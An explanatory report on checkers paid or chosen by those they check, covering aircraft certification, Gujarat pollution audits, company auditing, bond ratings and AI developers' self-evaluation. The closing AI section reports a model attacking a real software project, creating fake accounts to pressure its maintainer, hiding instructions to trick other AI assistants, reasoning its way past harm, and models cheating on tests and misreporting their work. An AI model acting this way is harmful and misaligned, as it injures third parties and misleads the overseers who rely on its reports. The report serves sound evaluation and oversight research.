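The practical case for delegation is still strong. De Luis, despite his criticisms of Boeing, told the Senate that some delegation would always be necessary because the leading experts on new aircraft technology work for manufacturers. The FAA could not easily replace 1,500 people at Boeing, and if it hired them, they would gradually lose touch with the newest designs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation does not have to compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

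Air travel's safety record also suggests that this system does not routinely approve dangerous aircraft. In 2019 the review team put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018.

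But the record is weaker evidence about company-run units than about aviation as a whole. Many aircraft flying in those decades were designed before Boeing's unit existed, and better training, maintenance and air traffic control also help prevent crashes. The FAA certified both the 787 and the 737 MAX under the newer system and later grounded both. Two aircraft are too few to show that company-run units are worse than the individual engineers the FAA used to supervise, especially because critics of delegation choose its failures as examples.

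Manufacturers also have a strong reason to want safe aircraft. The MAX crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Senate committee, so honest certification should be in the company's long-term interest. But that cost is as remote for the people making each decision as a lawsuit is for an auditor, and Boeing's bonuses did little to offset this. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual incentive award in 2022.

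De Luis thought FAA staff needed to understand what the manufacturers' experts were doing and how it affected the safety of the aircraft, but did not have to match their expertise. With that understanding, the FAA could delegate routine findings and keep new or critical systems for itself, but only if it learned of changes to those systems in time. In 2021 DOT OIG doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify such high-risk problems in future.

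## Auditors and inspectors chosen and paid by those they check

An outside firm paid by the company it checks depends on that company for its fees, just as Boeing's reviewers depend on Boeing for their salaries. The firm may lose those fees to a rival that reports fewer faults.

This kind of stake is easier to study than an employee's, because a regulator can change who chooses and pays the checker without changing the work being checked. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to make this change by lottery.

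### Pollution audits under the ordinary system

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

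Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the readings they reported.

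The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. To check the audits' accuracy, they sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

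At plants in the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of dust readings from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41% within it. Auditors also reported 73% of dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the colleges found 19% in that range. If plants had produced this cluster by cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges would have found it too.

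The auditors' reports also contained fewer very low readings than the colleges' reports. An auditor who only wanted to make the client look good would have no reason to overstate a clean plant's pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample. So auditors in this market seem to have gained from saving effort as well as from being lenient.

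Some of the gap may have arisen because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. But most of the gap disappeared in the reformed system, where plants also knew the date of the audit.

### What the reform changed

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

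These figures, calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants in the last season, compare the two systems.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reform thus removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, those in the ordinary system cleared about 65% of the readings that were over the limit (28.8 of 44.3), compared with about 14% in the reformed system (5.4 of 38.5). These rates are approximate because pollution varies from day to day, and because the researchers chose some of the ordinary plants for re-measurement to cover auditors who worked in both systems.

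Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed system than at other plants. Because this compares the same firms, the reform must have done more than attract more honest ones.

Some false reporting continued in the reformed system, where auditors put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, so the figures for auditors' accuracy do not cover them.

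### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had submitted audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

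Few additional plants came within the limits. The share of compliant readings rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many were so far above the limits that they could cut a great deal and still exceed them. At plants that discharged waste water without further treatment, for example, one common measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

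The regulator's penalties probably explain why these plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of these penalties.

The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. It falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

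A second experiment, run at the same time, tested whether more government inspections would have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) for a development research funder, describes how retired staff of the regulator increased inspections from about two a year per plant to about four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. These results were preliminary, and the difference between this fall and the 0.21 in the audit experiment is uncertain, so they do not show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

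### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the reformed group received all four changes, so the experiment can only measure their combined effect. Auditors may have become more accurate because plants could no longer dismiss them, because the fee covered the cost of measuring, because someone might check their readings, or because accuracy earned a bonus. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given clear answers.

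The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody re-measured the plant. Re-measurement might do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would continue to attract clients. A higher fee alone would be extra profit for an auditor who made up the numbers. These are economic arguments that the experiment did not test.

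Some of the data offer hints about individual parts. When the bonus began, reported pollution at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, and a different mix of firms took part in the second year. Either could have contributed to the rise. The bonus cannot explain the whole effect, because auditors at reformed plants were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

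There is also tentative evidence that re-measurement helps. In the last season the colleges also began checking readings at ordinary plants, and audit firms that had recently been checked in this way became more accurate at those plants. The firms still depended on the plants for their fees, so the chance of being caught may improve accuracy even where the client chooses the auditor.

India has since adopted part of the reform nationally. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned to projects at random, although another clause lists audits that a project's owner assigns. The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. If owners negotiate fees with their assigned auditors, the Gujarat results will be a poor guide to how well the new rules work.

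### The same problem in company accounts

Auditors of company accounts are in much the same position as pollution auditors in Gujarat's ordinary system, because the client chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. Moore and colleagues argued in a 2006 paper that this makes real independence almost impossible. They added that auditors often go on to work for clients, and that audit firms sell clients other services.

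Their argument does not require auditors to be corrupt. Suppose an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year the auditor may be approving a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it, and by the fourth both may be hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron.

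The auditor's task may add to the bias. In experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, people were more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Auditors mostly approve or reject accounts the client has prepared, which is a reason to have them make their own assessments. However, changing the order of the tasks made no detectable difference in Moore's later experiment with professional auditors.

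The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants acknowledges the pressures on auditors but holds that they can be independent enough for readers to rely on their work, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Nelson, a critic of the 2006 paper, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The evidence at the time was too weak to settle the dispute, so the two sides disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof.

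### Consulting fees, tenure and rotation

Consulting gave auditors a reason to keep clients happy. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. An auditor who lost a client over a disputed figure could also lose a consulting contract worth more than the audit.

The evidence on whether consulting made audits worse is much less clear. Moore and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that high consulting fees biased auditors, and six others that make this conclusion controversial. Companies that buy a lot of consulting also tend to differ from those that buy little. For example, they may be growing fast or reorganising, which makes errors more likely whoever audits them. Consulting may even help an auditor understand the business better.

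The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling some non-audit services, though not tax services, to their audit clients. The ban removes part of auditors' financial stake in their clients, but clients still pay them the audit fee.

Long relationships between auditors and clients are another common concern. Moore and colleagues cite several studies, the latest from 1992, that found that audit quality declined as the relationship lengthened. Familiarity could cause such a decline, but so could the client's choice of auditor. Suppose that half of all auditors are strict and half are lenient, and that clients dismiss a strict auditor after three years but keep a lenient one for ten. Every relationship longer than three years will then be with a lenient auditor, even if no auditor has become more lenient.

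Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but this finding is open to the same doubt. They may be punishing the auditor, or they may be changing auditors because they are in trouble, as such companies also change their managers, banks and advisers. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors harms audits.

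Compulsory rotation is meant to prevent auditors from becoming too close to a client. US law requires only the lead partner to change every five years, so the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Moore and colleagues wanted the firm itself to change, but they acknowledged that research on whether this helps was mixed. A new firm has no earlier decisions to defend, but it also knows less about the business and can miss errors even when it is unbiased.

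Rotating auditors was clearly not enough in Gujarat. The ordinary system there already required plants to change audit firms after three years, and auditors still cleared most of the violations. If the client chooses the next auditor, a firm that has to leave one client still needs a reputation for leniency to win another. Rotation may still have helped somewhat, but nobody compared Gujarat's plants with similar ones that could keep their auditors.

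Moore and colleagues therefore proposed rotation as part of a larger set of reforms. A company would hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and could not dismiss it during that time. The firm could not sell the company any other services, and its staff could not take jobs there. The board's audit committee, instead of the managers, would choose the firm.

Under a more radical proposal from the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, companies would buy insurance against errors in their accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. An insurer that has to compensate investors for a major error has a reason to want a strict audit. Investors would also see a high premium as a sign that the insurer had doubts about the accounts.

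### Why a good audit is hard to recognise

Checking a company's profits a second time costs more than remeasuring chimney dust as Duflo's team did, because many figures in the accounts depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. So researchers mostly have to judge audits by what happens later, for example whether the company has to correct its accounts.

Such corrections reveal only a small part of the difference between strict and lenient auditors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies have a major error in their draft accounts. A strict auditor catches 40 of the errors and misses 10, while a lenient one catches 25 and misses 25. If a third of the missed errors eventually come to light, investors will see about three corrections per 1,000 companies with the strict auditor and eight with the lenient one. The lenient auditor misses two and a half times as many errors, but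 the visible difference is five companies in 1,000, which a slightly riskier group of clients could also produce.

Corrections can make a good auditor look bad. When a company changes auditors, the new firm may find errors that its predecessor missed and make the company correct them. A researcher who counts corrections in the year of the change could conclude that changing auditors had made the accounts less reliable.

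Researchers can also count how often auditors issue critical opinions, but a high count may reflect excessive caution.

These problems affect null results as well as positive ones. A study may find no difference in audit quality between auditors with large and small consulting fees because the fees do no harm, or because its measure of quality is too crude to detect the harm.

### What holds auditors back

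Auditors also have reasons to be strict. Investors can sue an audit firm that approves false accounts, and a firm known for bad audits may lose clients who want investors to trust their accounts. Arthur Andersen's closure showed that even one of the largest firms could collapse.

These incentives act mostly on the firm, while individual partners make the decisions. A firm with thousands of clients can lose one without much harm, but the partner in charge of that client may have built a career on it. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but Moore and colleagues recount that leaders at the highest levels of the firm overruled the group's recommendations about Enron.

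The threat of lawsuits also weakened before the scandals. Under a 1995 law that the accounting industry had supported, an audit firm that shared the blame for a securities fraud generally had to pay only its own share of the damages. Before that, investors could recover the whole amount from the audit firm if the company had gone bankrupt.

Concern for reputation can make an auditor stricter or more lenient. Investors value a strict auditor, but the client does the hiring, and a manager with something to hide values a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that pollution auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market. Evidently some plants wanted accurate audits, but too few to make the market reliable.

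Inspection is the closest equivalent to the re-measurement in Gujarat. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the work of US auditors. An inspector who selects an audit and examines the evidence behind it can catch a lenient judgement years before it causes a scandal, or even if it would never have caused one. Audited companies cannot choose or dismiss the inspectors, but the effect of inspection depends on how often it happens and on the consequences of a bad result.

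### US audit oversight in 2026

The PCAOB, which answers to the SEC, can inspect and punish audit firms. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it and planned to shrink its workforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Early in 2026 the SEC removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and appointed new ones, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026).

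The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, which is 9.4% less than the year before, according to CFO Dive. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the SEC cut the total they pay by 18.4%, to $306 million. The fee resembles the central fund in Gujarat because no company or audit firm can reduce its payment by finding a friendlier inspector. Companies and auditors can still lobby for a smaller or more lenient regulator. The accounting industry did so successfully in 2000, when the SEC weakened its plan to restrict consulting after 46 members of Congress questioned it.

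The new chair of the PCAOB, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the firms the board inspects, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Someone with that career knows how audits go wrong, but may also sympathise more easily with auditors than with investors. New administrations have changed the board before, according to the same article.

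Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients and areas of the accounts. He said this could allow the board to inspect more audits. It could also give firms some influence over where inspectors look. A firm that sincerely underestimated a client's risk would steer inspectors away from the audits where its judgement was worst. Selecting some audits at random, as the colleges did in Gujarat, would reduce that danger.

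Audit firms' internal checks are about to become more important. QC 1000, a new standard on how firms control the quality of their own work, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

Other changes this year are mixed. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it revoked the registration of 97 audit firms, its largest mass revocation so far (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). It also divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including one for firms in global networks and one for unaffiliated firms (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The number of revocations is a poor measure of strictness because it depends on how many firms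 broke the rules and how seriously. A better measure would be how often inspectors find serious faults in randomly chosen audits, tracked over several years.

### Bond ratings and car emissions tests

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, provide a cleaner test of how the source of payment affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). When Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds and S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

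In this natural experiment, both agencies rated the same bonds. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it does not easily explain why S&P caught up. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had a larger conflict of interest, such as those from issuers likely to pay higher fees. An unrelated change in S&P's methods is therefore a less likely explanation, though the evidence comes from a single switch at one agency. The evidence also shows only that S&P's ratings became more favourable, but not that they became less accurate, because the earlier ratings may have been too harsh.

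Later research has found similar results. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Garages that test cars for excess emissions depend little on any single driver, but drivers who fail a test can take their custom elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed.

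This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, and garages with more competitors nearby may test newer or better-maintained cars. But garages lose customers after failing their cars, which fits the explanation that garages pass cars to keep business. It also suggests that a checker with many small clients is not independent if all of them prefer a lenient one.

Carbon offsets are a recent case in which critics blame client-paid auditing. Companies buy offsets to pay for emission cuts elsewhere, and outside auditors check that the projects deliver those cuts. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of the credits issued might not represent real cuts. Their longer study, summarised in Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest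 voluntary registry.

In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra objects that the researchers chose those 95 of the 2,485 registered projects because they already knew the projects had overstated their credits. The objection is fair as far as the 95 are concerned. A sample of failures, like an accident inquiry, can show how auditors missed problems, but not how often they miss them or whether auditors paid by someone else would have done better.

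### Which features the evidence counts against

The evidence is strongest against the arrangement as a whole, where a client chooses, pays and can drop its checker and nobody re-examines the checker's work. Replacing that arrangement in Gujarat caused a large fall in false reports, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment covered one heavily industrial region for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if, for example, the people re-measuring the plants began to collude with the auditors.

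The change at S&P is the best evidence on the effect of client payment alone. It is good evidence of a bias towards favourable verdicts, but much narrower than a trial across many firms. The Gujarat experiment does not separate the effect of payment from that of choice, because plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors at the same time. Funds raised for the study paid for the reformed audits, whereas a permanent scheme would probably have to charge the plants, as the PCAOB charges companies. That should not bring back the bias if the charge is the same whatever the auditor finds, but the experiment did not test this.

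Competition for clients probably encourages leniency too, although the evidence from garages shows only an association. The case against consulting fees and long relationships rests mainly on plausible reasoning and on disputed or ambiguous studies of company audits. Banning consulting or forcing clients to change auditors may still be sensible, but clients would still choose their next auditor under either reform.

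## What is known about AI developers judging their own models and fixes

AI developers do most of their own checking, and they decide which outsiders may test their models and on what terms. Direct evidence on how well they judge their own models and fixes is recent and limited. It consists mainly of the developers' own documents, a few outside tests of the same models, and one incident that a developer and a government institute both investigated.

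### How a developer declares a model fixed

A developer can change a model's behaviour by training it further, adding filters that block certain requests, or rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document published with each new model. Its own staff generally build and run the tests, and it publishes the conclusions under its own name.

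A developer's claim to have fixed a problem can be very short. In the system card for its 2026 model Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse and that some areas of child safety needed work. It said that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai had "largely" dealt with these problems, and that it was working on them in training for later models. A reader cannot tell from "largely" how often the problems still occur. The fix also applies only to claude.ai, because businesses that run the model in their own software write their own system prompts.

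Outsiders supply some of the evidence, but Anthropic still writes the summary and draws the conclusion. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic cites a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In the card for the next version, it notes that testing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research.

The checks can also be quick. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of an earlier model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use. A day leaves little time to test how a model behaves on tasks that last for hours.

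Readers can also misunderstand the scope of a test. Three days after publishing a risk assessment of that model in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. The company deserves credit for the correction, but readers who saw only the first version could have thought the monitoring was better tested than it was.

### Two accounts of one incident

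In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the worst run, the model targeted a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

UK AISI and the developer, Anthropic, both published their investigations on 23 October. AISI's account is *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), with a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. Anthropic's is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

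Anthropic and UK AISI agree on the main facts. Anthropic says Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. This is consistent with UK AISI's *Incident Report* from August, which counted ten such runs among 122 across all the models.

Anthropic judged the incident no more leniently than AISI did. AISI called it serious but said it had caused no real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the actions had affected real people and organisations, and described the model's conduct as severe. With financial controls, by contrast, managers often graded a fault as less serious than the auditor did. However, Anthropic knew that AISI was about to publish its own grade for the same event, so a lenient grade from Anthropic would have been easy to spot.

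The two also agree that the immediate cause was Mythos 5's tendency to conclude, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The two disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Anthropic's explanation is the more flattering one for the company, though that doesn't make it wrong.

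AISI had a stake too, because the test was its own. It had deliberately given the models internet access and had the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Cyber Daily reported in August that AISI had also set up the exercises incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, since it thought their training made that unnecessary. According to The Record, AISI admitted at the time that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

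The October report deliberately covers only the model's alignment, which is a legitimate subject but also the part of the story that reflects best on AISI. Anthropic points out near the start of its account that AISI had turned the internet access on and the safeguards off, so I would read the August and October documents together.

UK AISI then certified its own repairs. It had paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a rethink of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, but AISI itself declared the changes made.

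The two accounts are also not fully independent of each other. Järviniemi and colleagues say the teams worked closely together and discussed their findings. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review, which should be a better test of both accounts.

### What Anthropic had said about the model beforehand

Before the incident, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 about as well aligned as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and better aligned than other developers' models, though it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. AISI's follow-up provides a rough check on that judgment.

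Järviniemi's team built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
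| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5 was not comparable to Opus 4.8 on this behaviour. But AISI designed the exercises to reproduce a fault it already knew Mythos 5 had, while Anthropic's verdict covered a much wider range of behaviour. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of working memory before finishing, so the 8% figure may be too low. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm in their written reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier.

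Anthropic has since changed its view. In September, it wrote that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. In the system card for the next version, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

So the first verdict was too favourable in at least one important respect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had already questioned how reliable such assessments are, after Anthropic concluded in April that an earlier model had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. But it is much less clear that Anthropic's stake made the verdict too favourable. Its testers may simply not have thought of this kind of failure, just as an engineer who misunderstands a fault writes a test that misses it. A disinterested team using the same tests might have reached the same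 conclusions.

### Fixes that outsiders tested again

In January 2026 the social network X said it had stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. The fix seems to have worked mainly where the public could see the results. Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised images in the large numbers that had caused the scandal, but the separate Grok chatbot still produced them in response to most of the reporters' requests, even when the reporters said that the person had not consented.

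The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 held up much better. Anthropic reported in September that biased reasoning had declined across its models and suggested that changes in training were responsible, though it did not present the new version as a fix for this one fault. In AISI's exercises, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% to 0.3%, but these exercises used new scenarios and did not repeat the original test.

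The newer Anthropic models recognised far more often that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. That recognition casts serious doubt on the result, since a model that behaves well because it recognises the test may not behave well elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall comes from better alignment.

OpenAI's biosecurity repair to GPT-6.2 Astra also held when SecureBio retested it, but on the original task, and OpenAI had invited the tester.

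These three cases are not a representative sample, because each was chosen for having both a public claim by the developer and a public later test by an outsider. Journalists are likely to retest fixes that look weak, and developers are likely to invite outsiders when they expect to pass, so the selection could make developers' claims look either less or more reliable than they usually are.

### Results that developers can leave out

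Developers can also choose which test results to disclose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, even if every vote is honest. If a company submits ten equally good versions of a model and chance shifts each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The same bias arises when a drug company runs several trials and publishes only the most favorable one.

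Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they also had a stake. The site's operators objected that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. That is a fair reason to leave unreleased models out of the ranking, but it doesn't rule out stating how many versions a company tried.

Some outside reviewers now at least state what the developer could have suppressed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic had the right to redact any part of METR's review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method after the company's comments. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

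Readers can therefore trust that this review is intact. But outsiders might not learn of a review that a developer had vetoed, so published reviews could be more favorable than reviews as a whole. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts the freedom to communicate findings without undue influence as part of an evaluation's independence, and a developer's right to veto falls short of that even if it is never used. METR expects different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

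UK AISI has been willing to publish unwelcome results. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before public release, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

### Failures that developers report themselves

There is a good deal of evidence that developers disclose some of their failures. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site where programmers get Python software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

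Anthropic blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment, and repeated that explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reports that Anthropic also said its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Those safeguards were off at the time, so this claim is also a self-certification.

The admissions in Anthropic's August risk report were less dramatic but perhaps more embarrassing. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists several, including that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had once left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either. A report in October described unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic graded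 the impact as minimal.

Outside tests have also sometimes supported developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research among the four models AISI tested.

Anthropic's disclosures are evidence of candour, especially those that nobody else could have made, but they cannot establish how much the company missed or left out. Its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the gap, and a fourth incident, after it began assembling transcripts to share with METR. The first review was therefore incomplete without any sign of bad faith, and preparing for an outside reviewer exposed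 the omission before METR had reviewed anything.

### Models that judge their own work

Developers increasingly use AI models to do the checking, which adds a newer kind of self-review. In the simplest case, a model judges or reports on its own work.

Järviniemi's team tested this by stopping a copy of the July run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts to the model's notes suggesting that the maintainer was a real person, then let it continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

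The model often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made it acceptable to continue. The team calls this a form of motivated reasoning, probably directed at finishing the task, but admits that its evidence about how this arose in training is indirect.

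Models' reports on finished work have similar problems. AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models' write-ups of their own AI research overstated the results. A developer relies on the same kind of report when it lets a model repair a fault and then accepts the model's claim that the repair works.

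### Models that grade their relatives

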